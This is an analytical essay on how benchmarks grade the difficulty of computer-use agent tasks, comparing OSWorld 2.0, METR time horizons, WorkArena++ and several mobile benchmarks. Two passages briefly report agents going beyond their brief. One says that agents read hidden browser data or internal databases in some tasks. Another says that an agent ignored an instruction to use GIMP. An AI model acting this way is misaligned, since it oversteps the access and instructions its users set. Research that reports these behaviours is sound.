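The paper gives percentages without group sizes, but the only sizes that fit them and add up to 108 are 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks. The two longest time bins together also contain 38 tasks. With these group sizes, the tasks that were hard for agents included 29 of the 38 human-hard tasks, 35 of the 61 human-medium tasks and 4 of the 9 human-easy tasks. Only one human-easy task was easy for agents.

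*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agent difficulty broadly follows human difficulty except at the easy end. The trend isn't strong. Of the 108 tasks, 68 were hard for agents, so guessing "hard" every time would be right 63% of the time. For tasks that take a person over two hours, the same guess would be right 76% of the time.

The exception at the easy end is based on nine tasks. If agents had found one more of them hard, the share would have been 55.6%, almost the same as for medium tasks. The paper's explanation is still plausible: some tasks that people finish quickly require fast reactions, as in the booking task with the moving pop-up, or checking an edited video by eye.

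Averaging over five models also makes it hard for any task to count as easy. The five probably include MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, as in the paper's other five-model comparison, and each had an overall partial score of only about 22%. If both scored zero on a task and the other three models scored perfectly, the mean would be 0.6, and the task would be graded medium. If the average included only the strongest agents, more of the tasks that are easy for humans would probably be graded easy.

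### METR's time horizon

METR expresses an agent's capability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, on which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them, and runs each agent six times per task. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. Let $t$ be the human time for a task, $h$ the agent's horizon and $\beta$ a number that describes how strongly success depends on time. The curve is

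$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t = h$, the probability is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by $e^\beta$. On METR's own tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6, so the odds fall by a factor of 1.8 per doubling. To get from 50% to 80% success, the odds must rise from 1 to 4, which requires a task about a fifth as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

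METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubles every 196 days over the long run. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The curve describes averages, and even in software work, two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the original paper, agents also did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

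### Does the time horizon carry over to computer use?

OSWorld 2.0 argues that human completion time only partly predicts agent failure. In its results, agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer, but success also depends on what the agent has to perceive and how quickly it has to react. The share of tasks on which agents used at most 150 steps reportedly fell from 20.8% for human-easy tasks to zero for human-hard ones. These figures are hard to interpret because 20.8% isn't a possible share of the nine human-easy tasks, so the breakdown must have used a different grouping.

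METR had looked at computer use a year earlier, as one of several domains, and estimated that horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. For an agent with a software horizon of 100 minutes, that means a computer-use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

METR considered poor tooling as one explanation, since Xie and colleagues had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled. But this might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the page structure as text.

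Epoch AI also used OSWorld to show how much time horizons depend on the type of task. At the time, the best systems solved a little over 40% of OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Yet AI could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

METR's study, published before OSWorld 2.0, anticipates the objection. METR says a time horizon is valid only where human time strongly predicts how hard a task is for AI. It excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if $\beta$ is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Time can be a poor guide to difficulty on video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for a large difference in length. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps to answering a question.

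METR did not apply this test to OSWorld. It had only overall scores for the benchmark, so it assumed that $\beta$ was 0.6, the average on its software tasks. Its horizon estimate therefore assumes the relationship between human completion time and agent failure that OSWorld 2.0 questions. METR acknowledges high uncertainty about OSWorld and lists getting task-level results for it and three other benchmarks first among its future experiments.

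GPT-4V's published 2024 results by tier allow one rough check. If typical times in the three tiers were 40, 110 and 400 seconds, the fall in success rate from 16.78% to 4.59% implies a $\beta$ of about 0.4. That is above METR's cut-off but below the value METR assumed.

The other check uses GPT-5.5's results on OSWorld 2.0. If $\beta$ is 0.6 and the tasks in the five time bins take 30, 65, 110, 150 and 210 minutes, a horizon of about 9 minutes reproduces the actual total of 15 completed tasks. The table compares the curve's predictions with the results.

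| Expected time | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 6.5 | 6 |
| 45–90 minutes | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90–137 minutes | 2.5 | 4 |
| 137–163 minutes | 1.7 | 1 |
| 163–360 minutes | 1.0 | 0 |

The same curve predicts 79% success on a two-minute task. The best agents in the OSWorld 2.0 comparison scored 79–83% on OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes. Fifteen successes are too few to rule out other curves, and the two benchmarks differ in more than task length. Still, with a horizon of minutes instead of hours, METR's curve seems to describe fairly well how average success declines as computer-use tasks get longer, although it can't predict which of two 20-minute tasks an agent will fail.

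### Tasks that are easy for one side and hard for the other

In examples Xie and colleagues gave in 2024, agents failed to erase all the highlighting in a document or to make a slide title bold and add a note, which are simple tasks for a person who can find the right buttons. But they force-quit a frozen program from the command line and recorded system activity for 30 seconds with a specialized command, both of which people found harder. In another task, the agent was told to cut a clip from a video using the image editor GIMP but used a command-line video tool instead, so part of its advantage came from ignoring the instruction.

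The results by application show the same reversal. People did best in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress, completing 80.85% of tasks, and worst in the email program Thunderbird, completing 46.67%. GPT-4V, in the same set-up as in the tier results, did worst in Impress (6.38%) and best in Thunderbird (33.33%). Thunderbird had only 15 tasks, so its exact percentages aren't reliable.

Recent agents still show large mismatches. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested them on 300 tasks across desktop, phone and web platforms. They also timed people who had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before. The table covers the five platforms with published human times, which have 48 tasks each.

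| Platform | Average human time | Human success | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 207–213 seconds | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Android | 207 seconds | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 207–213 seconds | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 165 seconds | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 207–213 seconds | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

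Human completion time would not have predicted two differences in agents' success across operating systems. People took about three and a half minutes per task on both Linux and iOS and succeeded about equally often, but Gemini 4 Argon's success rate differed by 77 percentage points between the two. People were fastest on macOS, but all three agents did worse there than on Linux, Android or Windows.

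Shen and colleagues point to interface conventions that agents handle badly, such as picker wheels and on-screen keyboards on phones. The test setup may also contribute, because agents sent their actions in a different format on each type of platform.

Action counts would have given yet another ranking. Android tasks needed the fewest human steps, 45.6 on average, and macOS tasks the most, 89.4, although people finished the macOS tasks sooner. Shen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how quickly applications start and respond and how much people have to navigate and check. Waiting for an application to open takes a person time but probably adds little difficulty for an agent, much like the extra minutes in METR's video example.

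Shen and colleagues report that OS-Omni tasks take 1.8 times as long as OSWorld tasks, but they divide OS-Omni's average, 201 seconds, by OSWorld's median. Some very long tasks pull OSWorld's average above its median, so the real difference is probably smaller.

They also describe in general terms where people and agents differ. People cope well with small interface changes, unexpected dialogs and unsaved work, but are slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but have trouble with crowded layouts, long tasks that rely on memory, and results they have to save or confirm. In a travel-booking task, one agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. In a banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. A person could probably have caught either mistake in a few seconds by looking at the list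 of bookings or transfers, so the checking the agents failed to do would have added very little to a human completion time.

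## Reasoning demands and instructions that leave things unsaid

Two tasks can need the same number of clicks and take a person equally long, yet differ in how much the agent has to work out for itself. Benchmarks often call this "reasoning", but the word covers at least four demands:

- Planning an order of operations. Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena++*, ask the agent to schedule a batch of requests within a set period, without overlaps and in order of impact.
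- Applying a conditional rule. In the expense task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a policy document assigns conference airfare to account 10120 and subsistence to account 10148, so the agent has to classify each expense before it can fill in the form.
- Inferring what the instruction omits. The same form needs an employee number, which appears neither in the instruction nor in any email. The agent has to find it in an earlier expense report.
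- Knowing the domain or the software. Another OSWorld 2.0 task gives the agent an engineering drawing and asks it to rebuild the part in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, without naming any of the program's commands.

One way to tell these demands apart is to ask what addition to the instruction would remove the difficulty. For the first task, the addition would be the finished schedule; for the second, an account code beside each expense; for the third, the employee number; and for the fourth, a list of commands. The expense task makes two of these demands, so a single reasoning level would not show which one an agent failed on.

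Even a detailed record of a run may not show why the agent failed. In the FreeCAD run that *OSWORLD 2.0* describes, the agent skipped the menus and wrote Python scripts for the program, so it clearly knew the software fairly well. After 202 steps it had a plausible part with mostly correct holes but the wrong diameter for the main cylinder, and it scored 35%. It may have misread the drawing, or understood it and built the shape incorrectly.

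### The same workflow with and without the steps

WorkArena++ tests agents on the same workflows at two difficulty levels, which differ in how the agent learns what to do. It runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests, orders and records. The lowest level, L1, is the older WorkArena benchmark, with 33 single operations such as sorting a list or filling in a form with given values. Boisvert and colleagues chained operations like these into 341 workflows and presented each one at both L2 and L3, which makes 682 tasks. At L2, a chat message lists the steps, while at L3 the agent gets a ticket, as an employee would, that refers it to the company's knowledge base.

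In the expense example, the L2 instructions are to open the "Expense Lines" module, filter the list for descriptions that contain a certain code, and delete the duplicates, keeping one of each. The L3 instructions are only to complete "the following task", and the ticket on the screen refers to an article with the rules for managing expenses. The agent has to infer that it needs the article, find it, remember and apply the rules, then mark the ticket as complete.

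L3 doesn't really leave the rule unsaid, because the rule is written down elsewhere. L3 also requires more actions and tests memory. The agents in the original experiments received the current page and a log of their own earlier thoughts and actions, but not the earlier pages, so once an agent left the article, it had only what it had noted in its thoughts. A performance gap between L2 and L3 would therefore reflect longer tasks and a heavier load on memory as well as less explicit instructions.

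The benchmark also sorts its workflows into five skills, and the table shows how people and GPT-4o did on each. GPT-4o scored zero on every skill at L3.

| Skill | Workflows | Example | People, L2 | People, L3 | GPT-4o, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and problem solving | 66 | Even out the workload among staff | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Data-driven decisions | 156 | Pick the investments with the best return within a budget | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |
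| Information retrieval | 39 | Find the item lowest in stock on a chart and reorder it | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memorization | 28 | Set up a new employee's account and laptop | 91.7% | 91.7% | 14.6% |
| Contextual understanding | 52 | Recognize that a task is impossible | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |

People solved 46 of 49 tasks (93.9%) at each level. They seem to have had no trouble with the less explicit format, although 49 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The 15 volunteers had some advantages, including no limit on their actions and the ability to check at any time whether the system counted the task as solved. Eleven had also worked for ServiceNow, though seven of the 15 said they had never used the product.

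One problem people had with L3 tasks came purely from not knowing the software. Several volunteers set their ticket to "Closed - Complete" but didn't press "Update", so the change wasn't saved. The organizers told everyone about this, and the mistake stopped. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this hint can't explain the gap between people and agents, because the agents failed L3 tasks long before the final save.

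### Why a score of zero says little about L3

GPT-4o solved 42.7% of L1 tasks, 3.0% of L2 tasks and no L3 tasks. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral solved no tasks at L2 or L3. L2 and L3 each had 235 test tasks and a limit of 50 steps.

GPT-4o's 3.0% on L2 represents seven successes. If L2 and L3 were equally hard, the chance of all seven being in L2 would be less than 1%, so L3 was probably harder for GPT-4o. But the result can't show how much harder, because an agent that starts at 3% can lose at most three points, whether the ticket makes the work slightly harder or impossible. All seven successes were also on memorization tasks. GPT-4o scored zero at both levels on the other four skills, so the comparison can't show whether L3 was harder for those.

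Some agents got stuck at the beginning, for example by trying to edit locked fields in the ticket, so the zeros don't show that agents couldn't apply the rules in the knowledge base, either. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which compares models on several web benchmarks, also reports that some of its 0.0 entries for L3 are evaluations that were skipped to save money.

Measuring the effect of L3 requires a model that solves a good share of L2, and such models now exist. Lù and Reddy (2026) report in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* that Gemini 3 Pro solved 79.7% of L1 and 41.6% of L2, but they didn't test L3.

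Their results do help with the step from L1 to L2. If the compounding formula for actions also holds for whole L1 operations, the two scores imply how many operations $k$ an L2 workflow chains together:

$$k = \frac{\ln \text{L2}}{\ln \text{L1}}$$

| Model | L1 | L2 | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.7% | 3.0% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 41.6% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.5% | 21.1% | 2.9 |
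| Qwen3.5-27B | 57.0% | 18.9% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 2.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on Gemini's runs | 51.5% | 9.7% | 3.5 |

The implied chain is three or four operations long for every model. This is plausible, since the workflow for a new employee has five. Boisvert and colleagues present L2 as a test of planning and reasoning, but chaining alone could account for most of the drop. The fit doesn't prove this, because the real chains could be shorter and each operation harder. The 2026 results also come from 185 L2 tasks instead of 235. Still, we appear to learn little about a model's reasoning from its L2 score beyond what we learn from its L1 score.

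### Information that has to be recovered from the workspace

Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks go further than L3 by leaving needed facts out of the instruction. *OSWORLD 2.0* defines implicit-state inference as working out something that the task requires but that the instruction doesn't state and no single obvious source contains. The agent has to infer where to look, such as in an old submission, a log or a saved record. The benchmark tags 43 of its 108 tasks as requiring this kind of inference.

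The employee number is a mild case because the user's instruction leaves it out but suggests looking at a previously submitted report for personal details. In the run that *OSWORLD 2.0* documents, the agent opened the old report at step 139 and was filling in the new form's header at step 290, so it had to keep the details through about 150 steps of other work. The agent scored 76%, and *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the lost points to daily allowances and missing images in the attachments, not to the hidden number.

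Agents did about as well on the 43 tagged tasks as on the benchmark as a whole:

| Agent | Partial score, implicit-state | Partial score, all tasks | Completed, implicit-state | Completed, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.4% | 49.1% | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.3% | 49.5% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 41.5% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.4% | 22.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
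| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 24.1% | 21.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The overall figures for the Claude models come from runs with one action per step. With batching, Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of all tasks, so its apparent lead on the tagged tasks may only reflect a difference in settings. Across the five models, the average partial score is 36.6% on implicit-state tasks and 36.8% overall.

*OSWORLD 2.0* lists implicit-state inference among the lowest-scoring phenomena, but five of its ten challenge tags have a lower average partial score than implicit-state inference. The claim may be based on the paper's separate audit of runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. The audit labels a challenge "handled" if the agent reached it and dealt with it, "blocked" if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or found a shortcut.

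The audit is the better approach, because a tagged task's score mixes the tagged demand with everything else in the task. An agent can miss the hidden fact and still satisfy most of the checkpoints, or find it and fail on something else. It can also find hidden information in ways the designers didn't intend. GPT-5.5 read hidden browser data or an application's internal database in 16 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 read hidden browser data in 14. But the cleanest test would be to run each task twice, once as written and once with the missing fact added to the instruction.

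Some evidence from outside computer use suggests that noticing what is unsaid can be the main obstacle. *KWBench* (2026) gives models professional tasks without stating the underlying problem, and awards zero if the model misses a mandatory part of it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caught every mandatory part on only 27.9% of the tasks. On the tasks where they did so, the top 12 models each averaged between 72% and 84%. These averages partly reflect a selection effect, since each covers only the problems that model recognized, which may have been the easier ones.

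### Rating reasoning by hand

WorkArena++ assigns a task to L3 if its instructions come through a ticket, so nobody has to judge how implicit they are. Most attempts to grade reasoning depend on wording instead. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MobileGen, which generates training tasks for phone agents. One of its four difficulty measures is how hard the instruction is to understand. An easy instruction is a direct, concrete command. A medium one may include "some abstract goals" but stays concrete overall. A hard one is a high-level goal or a vague intention, and the agent has to fill in the details from common sense, domain knowledge or the user's habits.

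This scale is clear at its two ends but not in the middle. For example, "Clean up my calendar for next week" could count as a fairly concrete command with an abstract goal or as a vague intention. The hard level also combines two of the four demands, missing details and domain knowledge.

Kang and colleagues put the description of the chosen level into the prompt of the model that writes the instruction. They assume that the finished instruction matches that level, without having anyone rate it. The prompt also requires every instruction to name the app and quote any text the agent must type. So a "hard" instruction in MobileGen can leave less unsaid than an OSWorld 2.0 task that withholds a number the agent must enter.

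MobileGen does keep this measure separate from how hard the interface is to operate. A single reasoning level couldn't express the difference between two of its examples. In one, the instruction is ambiguous but the agent only has to find and tap ordinary switches in a calendar app. In the other, the instruction is plain but there are many fields to fill in.

Figures for how often raters agree on reasoning demands are hard to find. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that its judge models agreed with people about whether a result was correct on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints, but it gives no such figure for its challenge tags. Raters could probably agree on whether a particular fact appears in the instruction, but they are much less likely to agree on how hard it is to infer, especially for an agent. Boisvert and colleagues found that language models already knew a lot about ServiceNow, probably from public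 documentation, while many of their human volunteers were seeing it for the first time. A person's sense of how much specialist knowledge a task needs may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model has it.

### What longer thinking costs

Most current models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. *OSWORLD 2.0* tested GPT-5.5 at four effort levels, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at five, and Sonnet 4.6 at two. It compared their scores with the number of output tokens (small units of text) they produced, including those used for reasoning. The table gives the results at the highest effort with batched actions. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

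| Agent | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Completed | Partial score | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37,100 | $25.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150,000 | $33.6 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 224,000 | $72.4 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $351 |

Opus 4.8 produces six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but costs less than three times as much, probably because the cost also includes reading screenshots and the agent's own history at every step. The last few points in score are still expensive, since switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 costs about $3,900 more per hundred attempts for 2.4 more completed tasks, or roughly $1,600 per additional task.

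*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that extra inference raises partial credit but not completion. Its results look more like the reverse, since the completion rate rises by more than half from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8, while the partial score rises by about a tenth. But these are different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of a better model.

Testing one model at different effort levels can show which tasks benefit from more thinking. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday digital work and reports that GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of the tasks at low effort and 45.45% at maximum effort. The percentages imply 77 tasks, so the model went from 23 passes to 35. The pass rate rose most on analysis tasks, from 2 to 6 out of 11. Comparisons went from 4 to 8 out of 25 and lookups from 5 to 7 out of 16. Planning tasks and custom documents together went from 12 to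 only 14 out of 25. These groups are small, but they suggest that extra thinking doesn't help equally with everything that benchmarks call reasoning.

More thinking can also lower an agent's success rate. Lù and Reddy found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more often with a reduced thinking budget than with its default one in all six web environments they used to generate training data. The tasks were short, with successful runs averaging seven steps, and Gemini also wrote the tasks and judged the results.

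Longer thinking should help with some of the four demands more than others. Once the requests and their constraints are on the screen, an agent can work out a schedule by thinking alone. To find an employee number, the agent has to open the old report, so thinking helps only if it leads the agent there, and after that the work is mostly searching. Breaking down effort results by challenge tag would test this directly, but *OSWORLD 2.0* doesn't do so.

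## Combining data from several applications and sources

In OSWorld 2.0's expense task, the agent has to find the employee number in an old report and enter it in a new form many steps later. Benchmarks often treat this kind of transfer as a source of difficulty and measure it by counting the applications a task uses. This count is an imperfect measure, because a task can use several applications without transferring data between them.

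### Applications and information dependencies

Suppose a user asks an agent to set an alarm and send a friend a birthday message. The agent needs two applications, but it can do the errands in either order because neither depends on the other. If the user instead wants to text the friend a flight's arrival time, the agent still needs two applications, but it has to find the time in an email before it can send the message. This task has an information dependency, meaning that one part of the task needs a result from another.

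The phone maker vivo labels these properties separately. Its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent and a benchmark of 150 tasks, and sorts tasks into three classes:

- Single intent: the task has one goal.
- Independent intents (A + B): the agent can finish several subtasks in any order without passing results between them.
- Dependent intents (A → B): the output of one subtask feeds the next.

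A second label records whether the task uses one application or several, and a third records its length: up to 5 steps, 6 to 10, or more than 10. Because the labels are separate, a short task in a single application can have dependent intents, such as copying an order number into the same shop's help chat. BlueLM-GUI already scores 87.4 on this benchmark. When scores get too high to be useful, the designers can raise the share of dependent tasks without changing the shares for the other labels.

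Some subtasks depend on each other only in their order. In one of vivo's training instructions, the agent has to download an offline language pack and then switch to voice translation. The download must come first, but the agent doesn't need to remember anything from it.

A simple model shows what a dependency adds. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that an agent completes subtasks A and B when it has everything it needs, and let $r$ be the probability that it carries the result of A to B correctly. Then

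$$P(\text{both} \mid A + B) = ab \qquad P(\text{both} \mid A \to B) = arb$$

If $a$ and $b$ are 0.8 and $r$ is 0.9, the agent finishes 64% of the independent pairs and 58% of the dependent ones. If each subtask earns half the credit, the average partial score falls further, from 80% to 69%, because an agent that fails A now also loses the credit for B. A criterion for combining data should reflect $r$. The number of applications mostly affects the number of factors like $a$ and $b$.

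The number of applications in a task depends on how they are counted. *OSWORLD 2.0* treats each of its self-hosted websites as a separate service, so three tabs in one browser can count as three services. By this count, 64.8% of its tasks require at least two applications or services. The share rises to 75.9% when the count also includes applications and services that agents chose to open. For example, nine tasks require the code editor VS Code, but agents also opened it in other tasks to write scripts.

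### What application counts show

Scores tend to fall as tasks use more applications. In the original 2024 OSWorld experiments, GPT-4V solved 13.74% of single-application tasks and 6.57% of multi-application tasks, and MMBench-GUI also reports a drop. In *OfficeBench* (2024), Wang, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 65% of office tasks with one application, 60% with two and 21% with three. The agents in OfficeBench issued text commands instead of clicking, so trouble finding buttons can't explain the fall. Scores fell by about 5 points from one application to two and by about 39 from two to three, which suggests that each extra application doesn't add a similar amount of difficulty.

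Tasks that use more applications also tend to be longer. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people needed an average of 9.27 steps for 92 single-application Android tasks and 17.66 for 47 cross-application tasks. Under the compounding model for actions, an agent that solved half of the shorter tasks would solve only about 27% of the longer ones, even if it never lost information between applications.

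MAS-Bench also tested agents with shortcuts, such as a link that opens a page of search results directly. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the cross-application tasks through the interface alone, but solved 11 of them (23.4%) with shortcuts. The shortcuts didn't change the user's goal or which information had to move between applications, so the obstacle in those 11 tasks was probably getting through the interfaces, although a shorter route also gives an agent less time to forget something.

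*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed breakdown, with 128 Android tasks that use one to four applications. The paper tested 11 agents and concluded that moving information between applications is the main bottleneck for memory. The best agents scored 16 to 40 percentage points lower on tasks with four applications than on tasks with one.

This comparison is flawed, however, because 13 standard tasks, included as a baseline, make no special demands on memory and make the single-application group look easier. All 100 multi-application tasks require the agent to transfer information, so the 13 must be among the 28 single-application tasks.

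The published figures make it possible to exclude the standard tasks. M3A, the agent with the best single-attempt score, solved 42 tasks, and its success rate on memory tasks was 0.41 times its rate on standard tasks. Those figures are consistent only with M3A solving 9 of the 13 standard tasks and 33 of the 115 memory tasks. It solved 13 single-application tasks, including the 9 standard ones, so it must have solved 4 of the 15 single-application tasks that test memory. The table applies the same calculation to the next two agents.

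| Agent | One application, all 28 tasks | One application, 15 memory tasks (inferred) | Two (56 tasks) | Three (34 tasks) | Four (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 46.4% | 26.7% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| Agent S2 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 19.6% | 26.5% | 10.0% |
| T3A | 42.9% | 26.7% | 16.1% | 23.5% | 0% |

M3A's decline disappears. Agent S2 still does much worse with two applications than with one, and T3A somewhat worse, but both do better with three than with two. The four-application results cover only ten tasks.

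Memory was clearly a problem for these agents. M3A's overall success rate rose from 32.8% to 51.6% when it could use its whole earlier conversation with the model instead of a condensed record. But the number of applications wasn't a good measure of how much memory a task required. M3A correctly recalled and used 31.7% of the necessary information on single-application tasks and 43.8% on two-application tasks.

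### How the reimbursement task combines its sources

The expense task in OSWorld 2.0 shows how different the dependencies within one task can be. The user attended a conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim the registration fee, flights and accommodation. In the run that *OSWORLD 2.0* documents, the agent collected information from four sources before it filled in the form:

| Source | First key step | What the agent needs from it | Where it goes |
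|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement policy | 9 | Account codes and rules for attachments | Expense lines and attachments |
| Emails | 10 | Dates, amounts and receipts | Expense lines and attachments |
| Earlier expense report | 139 | Employee number and cost center | Form header |
| Bank account | 249 | Two flight charges and two accommodation charges | Check on the amounts |

At step 274, the agent wrote a script that assembled three attachments from screenshots of the evidence. It then filled in five expense lines and submitted the report at step 492. The paper counts five applications, but three were tabs in one browser, and the agent itself chose to use the fifth, the terminal.

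One accommodation receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, for a total of $2,353.99. An agent that multiplied the nightly rate by four would claim $1,846.00. The bank statement would reveal the mistake because it shows what the user paid.

An agent could enter every amount correctly without opening the bank account, because the emailed receipts already contain the totals. The employee number is only in the earlier report, so the agent can't complete the form without it. Counting applications, or even dependencies, would treat the bank account and the report alike. Checking only the final form also won't show whether the agent compared the amounts with the bank statement or copied them from the receipts.

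The paper doesn't attribute any of the points lost in this run to a mismatch between receipts and bank charges. The run also scored 76%, more than twice the score of the run on the single-application FreeCAD task.

### Cross-source reasoning, state tracking and conflicting information

OSWorld 2.0 has three challenge tags for work of this kind, and a task can carry more than one:

- Cross-source reasoning (46 tasks) means reconciling facts from several independent sources, such as a bank transaction, a receipt and a policy.
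- Multi-item state tracking (43 tasks) means keeping a large set of items correct, such as the rows of an order form. Typical errors are duplicating an item, or applying a rule to only some of them.
- Conflict disambiguation (39 tasks) means deciding which source to trust when information is outdated, contradictory or distracting.

Only the first necessarily involves more than one source. An agent can lose track of rows in a single spreadsheet or find two versions of a rule in a single chat. In some tasks, the contradiction appears only when a new message arrives partway through.

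The table shows the average partial score for tasks with each tag, with the share of tasks completed in parentheses.

| Agent | Cross-source reasoning | Multi-item state tracking | Conflict disambiguation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.9% (13.0%) | 52.5% (11.6%) | 48.0% (15.4%) | 49.1% (13.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% (13.0%) | 50.6% (14.0%) | 51.4% (20.5%) | 49.5% (13.0%) |
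| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.8% (10.9%) | 46.7% (11.6%) | 42.4% (12.8%) | 41.5% (8.3%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.9% (6.5%) | 23.2% (7.0%) | 24.3% (7.7%) | 22.3% (4.6%) |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 26.3% (6.5%) | 20.2% (2.3%) | 29.1% (7.7%) | 21.5% (2.8%) |

All five models had higher partial scores on cross-source tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. They averaged 40.5% on the 46 tasks tagged as cross-source, which implies about 34% on the other 62. The other tasks probably include more of the video editing, 3D modeling and layout work that these models do badly, since combining sources is unlikely to make a task easier.

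In one task, GPT-5.5 compared a schedule of project defenses from email attachments with the user's calendar, added the required defenses, and removed only the personal events that clashed with them, so it handled the cross-source part of the task. In another, MiniMax M3 identified the relevant applicants but delivered only one of the expected CVs. This was a failure of state tracking, since the agent did not keep track of the other applicants it had found.

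### More data in the same applications

A cleaner way to test these demands is to keep the task the same and add data. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with DataScope, a benchmark with 32 task templates on 14 Android applications. The agent has to apply an operation to every entry that fits the instruction and leave similar entries alone. These distractors have the same fields as the targets, so the agent can't tell them apart by format.

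In one template, the agent looks up next week's meetings, finds the related to-do items, writes an agenda for each meeting, looks up the attendees' phone numbers and texts them the agenda. The workflow is the same at every difficulty level, but the number of distractors (irrelevant events, to-do items and contacts) rises from 13 to 43 to 100. Application counts can be unreliable, since this template's specification uses five applications in sequence but the paper's overview lists it as a single-application task.

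A language model generates the variants of each template. Its prompt prohibits new applications, steps or types of output, and defines four levels:

| Level | Groups of target entries | Distractors | How similar the distractors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–2 | 2–5 | Clearly different from the targets |
| Medium | 2–3 | 5–8 | Similar in structure |
| Hard | 3–5 | 8–12 | Very similar, including near-duplicate names |
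| Very hard | 5–8 | 12–20 | Includes traps with one missing or slightly wrong field |

The ranges are only guidelines, as the meeting task shows. The published results cover three sets of 32 tasks, V1 to V3, with the same templates in each. Besides the success rate, the benchmark reports application progress, the share of applications in which the agent finished all the required work, and a scope score. The scope score is based on the number of correct changes ($TP$), unwanted changes ($FP$) and missed changes ($FN$) in each application:

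$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For example, an agent that correctly changes three of four targets and changes one distractor gets $6/8$, or 75%. The benchmark averages this score over the applications that needed changes and any others the agent altered.

| Agent | Measure | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a separate grounding model | Success | 18.8% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| | Application progress | 35.4% | 16.1% | 9.3% |
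| | Scope score | 38.4% | 21.3% | 13.2% |
| ATMem-UI (8 billion parameters) | Success | 6.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| | Application progress | 11.7% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| | Scope score | 15.7% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| MAI-UI (8 billion parameters) | Success | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Application progress | 8.8% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
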